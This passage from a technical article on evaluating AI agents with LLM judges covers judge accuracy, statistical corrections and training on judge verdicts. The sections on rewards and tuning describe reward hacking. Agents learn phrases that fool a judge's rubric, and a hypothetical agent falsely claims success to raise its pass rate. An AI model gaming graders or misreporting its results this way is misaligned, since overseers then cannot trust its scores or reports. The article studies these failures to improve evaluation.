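No panel of experts has confirmed a figure like that. In OpenAI's original study, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. Fable 5 is a much newer model, so a large improvement is plausible. But pinning human work to 1000 only sets the reference point on a scale built from the judges' verdicts, and doesn't make those verdicts agree with human experts. If the judges prefer models' formatting to professionals', every model gains relative to the human score. The announcement also doesn't explain how Artificial Analysis placed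 human work on the scale.

Ratings then moved even for models that hadn't changed. By July, Fable 5's rating had fallen to about 1756, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, an unofficial wiki entry on systems-analysis.ru. That 62-point drop in a few weeks is larger than the 47-point bias in the example. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had changed how it samples comparisons and re-anchored the scale to keep ratings more stable as new models join.

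Version 2.1 no longer ties the scale to people. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, at 1600. The November leader's 1866 points therefore can't be compared with the 1818 from June, and readers can't infer from the rating or the current scale how the leader would do against a professional. Finding that out requires direct comparisons with human work, preferably with human graders.

### Thirty judges of phone agents

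GDPval-AA has no reference ranking, so nobody can count how many positions its judges got wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test where that is possible. It uses 931 runs in which four agents attempted tasks in 59 apps on Android phones. Nine graduate students labelled the runs as successes or failures, with at least two students per run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

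Combining six judging methods with five underlying models gave 30 judges. Five of the methods came from earlier benchmarks. Some of these break the task into necessary steps and check each one, and another reads a text description of the screens. The sixth method simply shows the model the task, the actions and 48 screenshots spread over the run.

Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, with the plain method on Gemini 3 Flash scoring highest. In 25 comparisons with the older methods, the plain method was significantly better 15 times and never significantly worse. With GPT-5 mini, it used about 3,500 tokens per run, while the closest competitor used 21,900 for practically the same accuracy. Swapping the underlying model changed a method's accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points. Teams may therefore gain more from trying several models than from designing an elaborate procedure.

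The judges also made different kinds of mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five older methods got wrong:

| Underlying model | Runs that most methods misjudged | Good runs failed | Bad runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78 | 7 | 71 |

GPT-5 mini was conservative. It often relied too much on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. Qwen was permissive, and accepted half-finished work or overlooked conditions, such as a request for the *nearest* parking lot. A company that based its release decisions on Qwen's verdicts would approve too many agents, while one that used GPT-5 mini would reject some good ones.

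Neither judge showed the expected favouritism. After adjustment for general strictness, Qwen passed 8.8 points fewer of its own family's failed runs, and GPT-5 mini's small leniency could be chance. The lack of favouritism may be partly because judging whether a phone agent reached the right screen leaves less room for taste than judging a medical answer.

### Which kind of accuracy predicts a correct ranking

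For each of the 30 judges, Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by the success rate the judge gave them, and compared that ranking with the one from the human labels. They then looked at which property of a judge goes with a correct ranking. The table shows rank correlations across the judges, where 1 means that judges that scored higher on a property always gave better rankings, and 0 means no relation. In the second column, a value near −1 is good because judges that scored higher made smaller errors.

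| Property of the judge | Relation to a correct ranking | Relation to errors in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Sensitivity | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Its success fits the reported-gap equation, which multiplies the true gap by twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. If a judge's balanced accuracy is 90%, the reported gap is 80% of the true gap, and at 75% it is half.

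Precision, the share of passes that are correct, did not predict the ranking. A judge can reach high precision by passing only the most obvious successes. Wang and colleagues combined the six methods on GPT-5 mini. Passing a run when at least three methods passed it gave a precision of 90.0% and a sensitivity of 93.3%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered sensitivity to 67.4%. By the multiplier, the first rule keeps about 82% of a true gap and the second about 64%. The stricter rule also rejects about a third of the good runs, and if these come mostly from one agent, perhaps because it finishes tasks in an unusual way, the ranking can reverse.

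The choice of judge moved some of the 24 entries by as many as 13 places. The best judge's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human one, but this was a fairly easy test. The entries combine four agents of very different ability with six benchmarks of different difficulty, so many of the gaps are large. The same judge might not be able to order 15 leading models a few points apart. The study also measured the judges and their rankings on the same runs. When Wang and colleagues chose the best judge on five benchmarks and tried it on the sixth, it placed between first and ninth of 30, on average 2.2 points below the best judge on that benchmark.

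### Training an agent on verdicts

Developers also use verdicts as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Wang and colleagues trained the same small phone agent four times on easy tasks from AndroidWorld, changing only the source of the reward. One run used the benchmark's code check, and the other three used the plain judge, each with a different underlying model.

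The middle columns give each grader's mistakes on 205 AndroidWorld runs with human labels. These counts follow from the published accuracy, precision and sensitivity.

| Source of the reward | Good runs failed, of 78 | Bad runs passed, of 127 | Agent's success on easy tasks | On all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | 10 | 1 | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 11 | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 4 | 42.6% | 27.9% |
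| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5 | 18 | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate graders produced better agents. The code check's lead may be overstated, though, because the same check also measured the final success rates, so an agent trained on it could have learned to exploit its quirks. The three judges had no such advantage, and among them the more accurate ones still produced better agents.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen each made 23 mistakes, but GPT-5.2 tended to fail good runs and Qwen tended to pass bad ones. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts did slightly better, which Wang and colleagues take as a hint that passing bad runs harms training more than failing good ones. They call this only suggestive because the difference disappears on the full set of tasks when they compare the agents at the end of training instead of at their best point. GPT-5 mini also passed more bad runs than GPT-5.2 and still trained a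 better agent, so false passes can't fully explain the results.

False passes matter most while an agent is bad at its task. Suppose it succeeds in 10% of its attempts. With Qwen's error rates, the judge would correctly pass about 9% of all attempts and wrongly pass 13%, so 58% of the rewarded attempts would be failures. With GPT-5.2's rates, 27% would be. Once the agent succeeds half the time, these shares fall to 13% with Qwen's rates and 4% with GPT-5.2's. A team that starts training on hard tasks therefore has good reason to choose a strict judge, even if it would pick a more balanced one for a leaderboard.

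### When random errors become targets

Choosing the version a judge scores highest can exploit the judge's errors, even without any training. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a prompt. Their true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's error also varies between versions by 2 points, because it favors some phrasings. If both follow a bell curve and are unrelated, the version with the highest score will appear 5.3 points better than average, but only half of that lead is real. With 100 versions, the apparent lead grows to 7.1 points, of which 3.5 are real.

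In this example, the team still gets a better agent, but it overestimates the improvement. The team can end up worse off when the judge often passes a certain kind of failure and the search finds an agent that fails that way. Suppose one agent succeeds in 60% of its runs and reports its doubts, while another succeeds in 50% and always claims success. The judge passes 90% of the successful runs from both. It passes 10% of the first agent's failures but 40% of the second's, because it accepts the claim of success.

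| | Honest agent | Boastful agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Good runs passed | 54% | 45% |
| Bad runs passed | 4% | 20% |
| Judge's pass rate | 58% | 65% |

A team that measured the judge's specificity on the honest agent would have found 90%, but the same judge's specificity is 60% on the agent the team ends up choosing. Judges in Lù and colleagues' tests did accept false claims of this kind. Given enough pressure, a system may even start producing text that serves only to sway the judge.

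Researchers described the general problem before judges were common in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), whom Wang and colleagues cite, studied *reward models*, which developers train to score outputs in place of people. They established that optimising against an imperfect reward model worsens performance in a predictable way.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric gives the agent several small targets instead of one, and what the agent learns depends on how their scores are combined. When the refund agent's six scores are multiplied, a run without the customer's confirmation earns nothing. If they were averaged, that run could still earn five sixths of the points, and the agent would have little reason to ask.

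Multiplying the scores for six criteria can deny a flawless run its reward, however. If the judge correctly recognises each satisfied criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the run gets its reward only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Multiplication also concentrates training pressure on the criterion the judge checks least reliably. Suppose the judge sometimes accepts "I'll go ahead and refund that for you, okay?" as a request for confirmation, even though the agent files the return without waiting for a reply. This might be a rare error in ordinary grading. In training, runs that contain the phrase get the full reward and the others get none, so the agent learns to use the phrase more often.

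Errors in a judge's rubric can also affect how agents trained on its verdicts behave. Rodrigues's trip-planning judge counted warnings about wrong facts as errors, so agents trained on its verdicts could improve their scores by not mentioning each other's mistakes.

Training a model on its own verdicts also introduces self-preference. For example, if GPT-5's verdicts on its own code served as rewards, they would reinforce the faults it tends to pass.

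### Public rankings as targets

Developers also try to raise their leaderboard scores, not necessarily by cheating. In the Latent Space interview, Micah Hill-Smith, a founder of Artificial Analysis, says that labs come to target whatever people measure. His example is competition mathematics. Models became exceptional at it without improving as much at the everyday work it was supposed to represent. The only remedy he sees is to keep building new tests.

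Private test sets are Artificial Analysis's main defence. In September, the firm raised the share of its index that relies on secret questions or answers from 20% to 40%. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the tasks, though those in GDPval-AA are public, but it doesn't hide the judges' preferences. Artificial Analysis names its judges and their settings, as a transparent publisher should, so a developer can have the same three models compare thousands of drafts on other tasks to find out what they favour. If they favour a certain slide layout, an agent that learns to use it will also use it on tasks it has never seen.

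To find out whether a tuned agent has improved, a team needs a grader that wasn't used in the tuning. Using another model is cheaper than using people, but it may make the same errors as the first judge, since Kohli's nine judges often made the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues could tell that their agents had learned something because they tested all of them with a code check. Where no such check exists, people have to grade a fresh sample of the tuned agent's runs.

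## Correcting a judge's score with human labels

When people grade a sample of an agent's runs, a team can use their labels to correct the judge's score on the runs that nobody read. The runs that both people and the judge have graded form a *calibration set*.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues apply it to judges by running the pass-rate equation backwards:

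true success rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 refund runs and passes 66% of them. The team also has 100 runs that people found good and 100 that they found bad. The judge passes 90 of the good runs and fails 70 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. The corrected rate is

(0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60

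If an agent succeeded in 600 of 1,000 runs, the judge would pass 540 of the successful runs and 120 of the failed ones, for a total of 660.

The formula can also give impossible answers. This judge should pass 30% of the runs of an agent that always fails. If it passes only 25% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate is −8%. Lee and colleagues' code reports 0 in such cases, but a result far below zero is a sign that the measured error rates don't fit that agent.

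Lee and colleagues extend the method to scales with more than two grades. This requires more labels, because a judge with six grades has 30 error rates to estimate, compared with two for a pass/fail judge. In a simulation of 1,000 papers, the uncorrected judge rated 312 as "weak accept", when the true number was 250. Correction with 200 labels reduced the count to 265.

### Where the margin of error comes from

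A report that ignored the judge's errors would give 66%, plus or minus 3 points, a range that doesn't include the true 60%. An honest margin also has to reflect that sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a few labels. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the pass rate over n runs, θ is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, measured on m₁ good runs and m₀ bad ones. For the refund agent, the three terms in the brackets are:

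| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 1,000 verdicts | 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000 | 0.000224 | 25% |
| Specificity, from 100 bad runs | 0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 | 0.000336 | 38% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 good runs | 0.6² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 | 0.000324 | 37% |

Their sum, divided by 0.6², is 0.00246. The square root of that is 0.050, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. The agent's success rate is therefore between 50% and 70%.

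Three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Having the judge grade a million more runs would only reduce the margin from 9.7 points to 8.4, while doubling the labels would reduce it to 7.7.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates 10,000 times at each of 21 true success rates. The wider, corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The naive interval almost never did, except near a true success rate of 75%, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

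### Splitting labels between good and bad runs

For a fixed number of labels, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when roughly

bad runs / good runs = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp) / (1 − Se))

In the refund example, the ratio is 0.89, or 94 bad runs and 106 good ones, so the even split was already close to ideal. The rule matters more for a strong agent. If the same judge grades an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, an even split gives a margin of 9.7 points, while the rule's split of 150 good runs and 50 bad ones gives 8.4. A team doesn't know the error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them from a pilot of about ten runs of each kind.

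Someone has to read a run to know whether it is bad. To find 50 bad runs from an agent that fails a tenth of the time, people would have to read about 500 runs. The share of good runs among those 500 would give the agent's success rate to within 3 points without a judge.

Looking for bad runs only among those the judge failed ruins the estimate. The judge has failed every bad run in such a sample, so its specificity would come out as 100%.

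### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-powered inference* subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled runs:

estimate = judge's pass rate − average of (judge's verdict − human label)

Each pass counts as 1 and each fail as 0. Say the team draws 200 further runs at random, and people pass 120 of them and the judge passes 132. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high, so the correction lowers it from 66% to 60%.

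A tuned version, called PPI++, controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = human pass rate on labelled runs + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other runs − judge's pass rate on labelled runs)

If λ (lambda) is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if λ is 1, the formula reduces to the plain version. The method estimates the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is 0.53 here.

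Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for each method. With 200 random labels and 1,000 other verdicts, they imply these margins:

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.9 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.6 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate here than the human labels alone. It uses the labelled runs only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores that 60% of them were good, even though that share directly estimates what the team wants to know. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For pass/fail verdicts, no standard method beats the tuned version of prediction-powered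 inference.

They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using a tenth of the votes (41 to 49 per comparison) as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with the plain method and 27 to 30 with the tuned one. The usual formula gives narrower intervals, about 24 to 26 points, from those labels alone. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, agreed too weakly with the voters to add anything.

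In theory, tuning protects a team from a bad judge by moving λ towards 0. With very few labels, though, the estimate of λ is poor. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can then do worse than using the labels alone, and its software does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15 labels. Above that minimum, in about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real effect, the corrected tests kept false alarms at the intended rate, even when several judge biases acted together.

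### Labels from a different set of runs

Teams often want to reuse last quarter's labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage here because it still works when the agent's success rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. For example, an agent might have succeeded in 80% of the labelled runs but succeed in only 60% of live ones because customers now bring harder problems, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity remain 0.9 and 0.7.

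The judge passed 78% of the old runs, which made it look 2 points too strict. Prediction-powered inference adds those 2 points to the live pass rate of 66% and gives 68%. The tuned version relies more on the old labels and gives about 74%. Rogan–Gladen gives 60% because it doesn't use the old success rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, while Chen and colleagues leave shifts between old and live runs to future work.

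This protection holds when the agent's success rate changes, but not when the judge starts treating its successes and failures differently. If the agent has learned to describe its failures more confidently, the old specificity is wrong and so is the correction. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, and correcting each group before combining them. That helps if someone has guessed which feature affects the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a similar option for a method that builds the judge's two rates into the estimate.

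Human labels on a fresh random sample of live runs avoid the problem, and tuned prediction-powered inference is the better choice when a team can get them. Rogan–Gladen suits a team that can't get new labels but has good reason to think the judge still behaves as it did before.

### A judge that passes almost everything

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the small judge that passed nearly every failed run in the τ²-Bench tests, that number was about 0.04, so a one-point error in the judge's pass rate would move the corrected score by 25 points.

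*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar case with a large model. Mistral Large graded biology answers by Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. The divisor was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been guessing. The corrected success rate was useless because its interval covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

Tuned prediction-powered inference works better when the judge's scores are uninformative, because it falls back on the human labels. The team is then paying for a judge that doesn't improve the estimate.

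### Comparing two systems

To save labels, a team might measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct both agents' scores. But if both corrections use the same rates, they only run the reported-gap equation backwards:

corrected gap = reported gap / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge is better than guessing, applying the same correction to both agents' scores widens the reported gap but can't change which agent is ahead. If the judge has put the wrong agent ahead, the correction puts it further ahead.

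Fiedler shows how badly this can go. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions, so their true accuracy is known, and Gemma was 4.8 points better. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
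| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers, where the divisor was 0.38. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives the −33. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only the tuned method picked the right winner, but it estimated the lead at three times its true size. Doubling its labels narrowed the interval to 9.0–19.5 points, which still excludes the true lead.

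Fiedler recommends checking whether the divisor differs between the two systems before sharing error rates. The check found a clear difference in biology, but the difference in mathematics could have been chance. The models were practically tied in mathematics, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also requires labels for both systems, so a team saves labels only if it reuses the rates in later evaluations.

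Even separate corrections can scramble a ranking, because each one adds noise. Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models by win rate, using 100 random splits of the human votes into labels and test data. The table shows how often each method recovered the exact order that people's votes gave:

| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
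| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected ranking of the agents was usually right, and correcting it with only a few human labels made it worse on balance. A team that only needs to know which agent is better may do well to have people compare the agents' outputs directly. Crayton found that correcting for unequal errors moved the estimate in the right direction, but the estimate's interval was still too wide for it to replace direct ratings of the paired outputs.

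### When the labels are wrong too

All of these corrections estimate the score that the labellers would have given if they had graded everything.

If reviewers mislabel a random 10% of successful runs and 10% of failed runs, they will pass 58% of the refund agent's runs, though it succeeds on 60%. The corrected score will also be 58%. The error is larger for a stronger agent, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would get a corrected score of 82%. A 10% mislabeling rate is realistic, since two such reviewers would agree 82% of the time, and the annotators in Im's customer-service study initially agreed 84% of the time.

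Noisy labels also make the judge look worse than it is. Its sensitivity appears to be 0.86 instead of 0.90 when measured against these reviewers' labels, and its specificity 0.61 instead of 0.70. The divisor falls from 0.60 to 0.47, which widens the Rogan–Gladen interval by about a quarter.

Having several people grade each run reduces random mistakes but means fewer runs get labelled. Lee and colleagues suggest that when people disagree because they want different things, the target may have to be the spread of human judgments instead of a single right answer.

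### When a judge saves labels

If people have to label runs anyway, the judge is worth using only if it makes those labels go further. With tuned prediction-powered inference and unlimited free verdicts, Chen and colleagues' variance formula implies that each label is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels used alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the refund example, r is 0.62, so 200 labels do the work of about 325. With only 1,000 verdicts, they do the work of about 294. A correlation of 0.3 would stretch the labels by just 10%, while 0.9 would make them worth five times as much.

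The Rogan–Gladen correction requires a more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues show that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat using only human labels on a random sample. Even at 90%, it helps only when the agent's true success rate is between 17% and 83%. A team therefore gains least from it when its agent nearly always succeeds, which is often when the team is considering a launch.

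Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

In a larger test, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and judge each other's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and answering model. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs, and in none of the 56 on questions with images. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that verdicts are free and that finding the ideal mix of right and wrong answers takes no extra work.

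In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and each label was worth 1.45 labels used alone. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5, but correcting its score would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that passed everything would have been nearly as accurate. (Tuned prediction-powered inference might still have gained a little from some of the 50 pairs that failed.)

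Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a human label must cost before each of the six useful judges saves money. The thresholds were $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. Four of the six would save money at the $1 per comparison that Zheng and colleagues paid, and all six would if each label took an hour of an expert's time.

The savings may also be limited for the newest models. Feuer and colleagues cite a result from *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that correction can at most halve the number of labels required when the judge is only as accurate as the model it grades. A team testing one of the strongest models has no better model to use as the judge, so it should expect to need at least half as many labels as it would without a judge.

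### Choosing which cases to label

Random selection is the safe default, but a team can sometimes do better by dividing the outputs into groups first. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the answering model's stated confidence, had people check a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. The models often greatly overstated their confidence, but this doesn't bias the result because confidence is used only to group the answers.

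How the labels are divided among groups greatly affects the error. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy would have been about 2.8 points under simple random selection. Grouping lowered it to 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more labels, but raised it to 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, address a different problem, which is estimating how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. Their method uses other models as stand-ins for people:

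1. The judge and several other models score every output.
2. A program calculates how well the judge correlates with the other models over the whole set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size the team can afford to label, and picks the one in which that correlation is closest to its value for the whole set.
4. People label that subset, and the team calculates the judge's correlation with them.

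One method chooses which items people should label by finding a subset that is typical of how the judge's scores relate to other models' scores. This should work if the subset is also typical of how the judge's scores relate to people's. Over 75 combinations of judge, dataset and quality being scored, with between 5 and 50 labels each, the method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection. It needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical example, 25 labels chosen this way were as accurate as 50 chosen at random, which would save $1,042 at an expert rate of $500 an hour.

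Metric Match's advantage over random selection is small in any single use. It came closer to the truth in 53.8% of individual trials, and by 50 labels the two were about even. It's most useful for a team that can collect only 10 or 20 expert labels and wants to know whether a judge is worth pursuing. Unell and colleagues don't use it to correct an agent's score, and the labels it selects don't fit the formulas above without adjustment, because those formulas assume a random sample.

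### Putting a limit on bias

Some methods try to limit a particular bias instead of correcting an average. Feuer and colleagues' *bias-bounded evaluation* needs no human labels. A program makes changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer, and measures how far the judge's scores move. It then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. This guarantees that such a change will move the scores by more than a chosen tolerance only rarely, for example 1% of the time.

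The method meets its guarantee mostly by shrinking the judge's scores, which also shrinks real differences between answers. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, a judge whose scores typically move by half a point would need its scale compressed about fourteenfold. A judge that gave every answer the same score would easily meet the guarantee. Feuer and colleagues report that the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the originals on a chat benchmark, but they give the tolerance as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in others, so it isn't clear how strong the guarantee was for those results. The guarantee also doesn't cover biases larger than those the team measured.

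*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human labels to correct bias group by group. Its method adjusts the judge's stated confidence that one answer is better than another until that confidence is about right on average within many overlapping groups, a property called *multicalibration*. If the judge is 80% confident in the longer answer but people prefer it only 60% of the time, the method lowers the judge's confidence for such pairs. It can limit bias even in groups that nobody listed, provided the judge's errors on them show up in the numerical representation of the answers that the method uses.

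Human labels can also show when removing a judge's preference makes the results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that finds the best few answers while removing the judge's preference for length. On a set of news summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with people's quality scores, and the method found 43% of the best summaries with the preference removed, down from 52%.

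## The evidence a product decision needs

A judge that misses a third of an agent's failures can still be useful for finding transcripts worth reading, but it would be dangerous as the last check before a refund agent goes live, because the failures it missed would reach customers. A team should therefore start with how it will use the verdicts, work out which mistake would do the most harm, and collect evidence about that mistake.

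| Use of the judge | Costliest error | Main evidence | What rules the judge out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting runs for people to read | Failures that nobody reads | Human labels on a random sample of the runs it didn't flag | Its flagged runs contain no more failures than a random pile |
| Catching regressions between versions | A drop that nobody notices | Repeat verdicts on unchanged runs, and tests on known failures | Its verdicts on unchanged runs move as much as the drop the team wants to catch |
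| Choosing between two suppliers' models | Leniency towards one of them | Its error rates on each supplier's runs | It comes from one of the suppliers, or its error rates differ by more than the gap |
| Approving an agent that changes records | A false pass | Code checks of the records, and tests on known bad runs | It passes known forbidden changes |
| Publishing a ranking | Favouritism that moves a system up or down | A separate ranking from each judge, and human comparisons of near ties | The order changes with the judge |

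### Sorting runs for human reading

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 judges to look for problems such as risks to students' safety. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that at first only 0.6% of the judges' flags were real failures, so an analyst had to read about 167 flagged cases to find one. After the team changed the judges, 49% of the flags were real.

The team chose a model for each judge separately, softened the rubrics, and flagged a case only if repeated runs of the judge all failed it. Softer rubrics and unanimous votes both make it easier for a bad output to pass, so Russell also tested the judges on invented, extreme failures. All 21 judges caught every one, which is reassuring about the worst cases but doesn't show how many milder failures the judges now miss. If one run catches 90% of a milder kind of failure, and its misses are random, three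 runs will all catch it only 73% of the time.

A team can also have people review the cases the judge is least sure about. *Structure, Uncertainty, and the Flywheel* (Shivaram and Kale, 2026) reports that Wizard, whose AI assistant recommends products to shoppers, catches up to 69% of mistakes this way while people review only 25% of cases. Reviewing a random 25% would catch about 25% of the mistakes, so the judge's uncertainty helps reviewers find them. At least 31% of the mistakes still go unreviewed.

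To find out what a judge misses, people have to read some of the runs it didn't flag. If they read 300 of these at random and find no failures, the failure rate among unflagged runs is probably below 1%. In 100,000 unflagged runs, that could still mean up to 1,000 failures, which a shop might accept if they were clumsy apologies but not if they were wrong refunds.

### Catching regressions between versions

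A *regression* is a task that an earlier version of an agent handled correctly and a new version gets wrong. Last month's scores aren't a safe baseline for finding regressions, because the judge may have changed since then. A team can avoid this problem by keeping the old version's runs and having the judge grade them again alongside the new ones. Grading the old runs twice also shows how often verdicts change on identical runs. If 2% change, about four verdicts in a set of 200 tasks will differ even when the agent is the same.

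A judge's errors also make a regression harder to detect. Suppose an agent's true success rate falls from 90% to 85%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would report a fall from 84% to 81%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a team needs about 2,500 runs of each version, compared with about 680 if the grading were perfect. (Running both versions on the same tasks reduces both numbers.)

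Many regressions affect only one kind of task, such as refunds to gift cards, and barely move the overall rate. *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends writing checks for failures found in real transcripts rather than imagined ones. Some of these failures can be checked with a line of code, and building a judge makes sense only for those serious enough to justify the work. The team can then keep a few bad runs of each kind and confirm before every release that the judge still marks them as failures.

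### Choosing between two suppliers' models

When a supplier releases a new model, its customers have to decide whether to switch. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a research summary from the National University of Singapore, describes judges that pass more than 96% of good outputs but catch fewer than 25% of bad ones. If a judge passed 96% of good outputs and caught 25% of bad ones, a true ten-point lead in the share of good outputs would shrink to about two points in its results.

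Combining 14 judges by majority vote reduced the worst error in the estimates only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Treating an output as bad if at least four judges rejected it reduced the worst error to 2.8%, though another team would need its own labels to know whether four is the right number for its panel. A statistical correction based on human labels for five models did best, at 1.2%, but the labelling took about 200 hours. Even then, if the estimates for two models were off by 1.2 points in opposite directions, the gap between them would be off by 2.4 points.

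About 9.7% of the judges' outputs in this work were malformed or missing. A team should count missing verdicts separately for each supplier, because dropping them could distort the comparison if one supplier's outputs cause more of them than another's.

The team should use a judge from a developer unrelated to either supplier. If the judge compares outputs in pairs, the team should run every pair in both orders. It still needs human labels for both suppliers' runs, because even an outside judge can overlook one supplier's typical failures more often than the other's.

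### Approving an agent that changes records

Code should check the database records first, and the judge can then assess what code can't, such as whether the agent explained the decision clearly. Judges that read only transcripts often passed forbidden cancellations in Im's airline tests, so their approval can't replace that check.

A company's policy may also contain dozens of rules, and judges become more lenient when they apply many rules at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues) describes a chatbot that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep and didn't suggest asking a doctor. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked the answer against only the rule on regulated advice, it found a violation. When it checked the same answer against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, a public document that includes this rule, it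 found none. Such inconsistencies became more common for every model tested as the number of rules grew, and prompting the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably reduce them.

Checking each rule in a separate call avoids the problem. At Langfuse's prices, a policy with 40 rules would cost between $0.40 and $4 per run. That is affordable for a few hundred release tests but expensive on live traffic.

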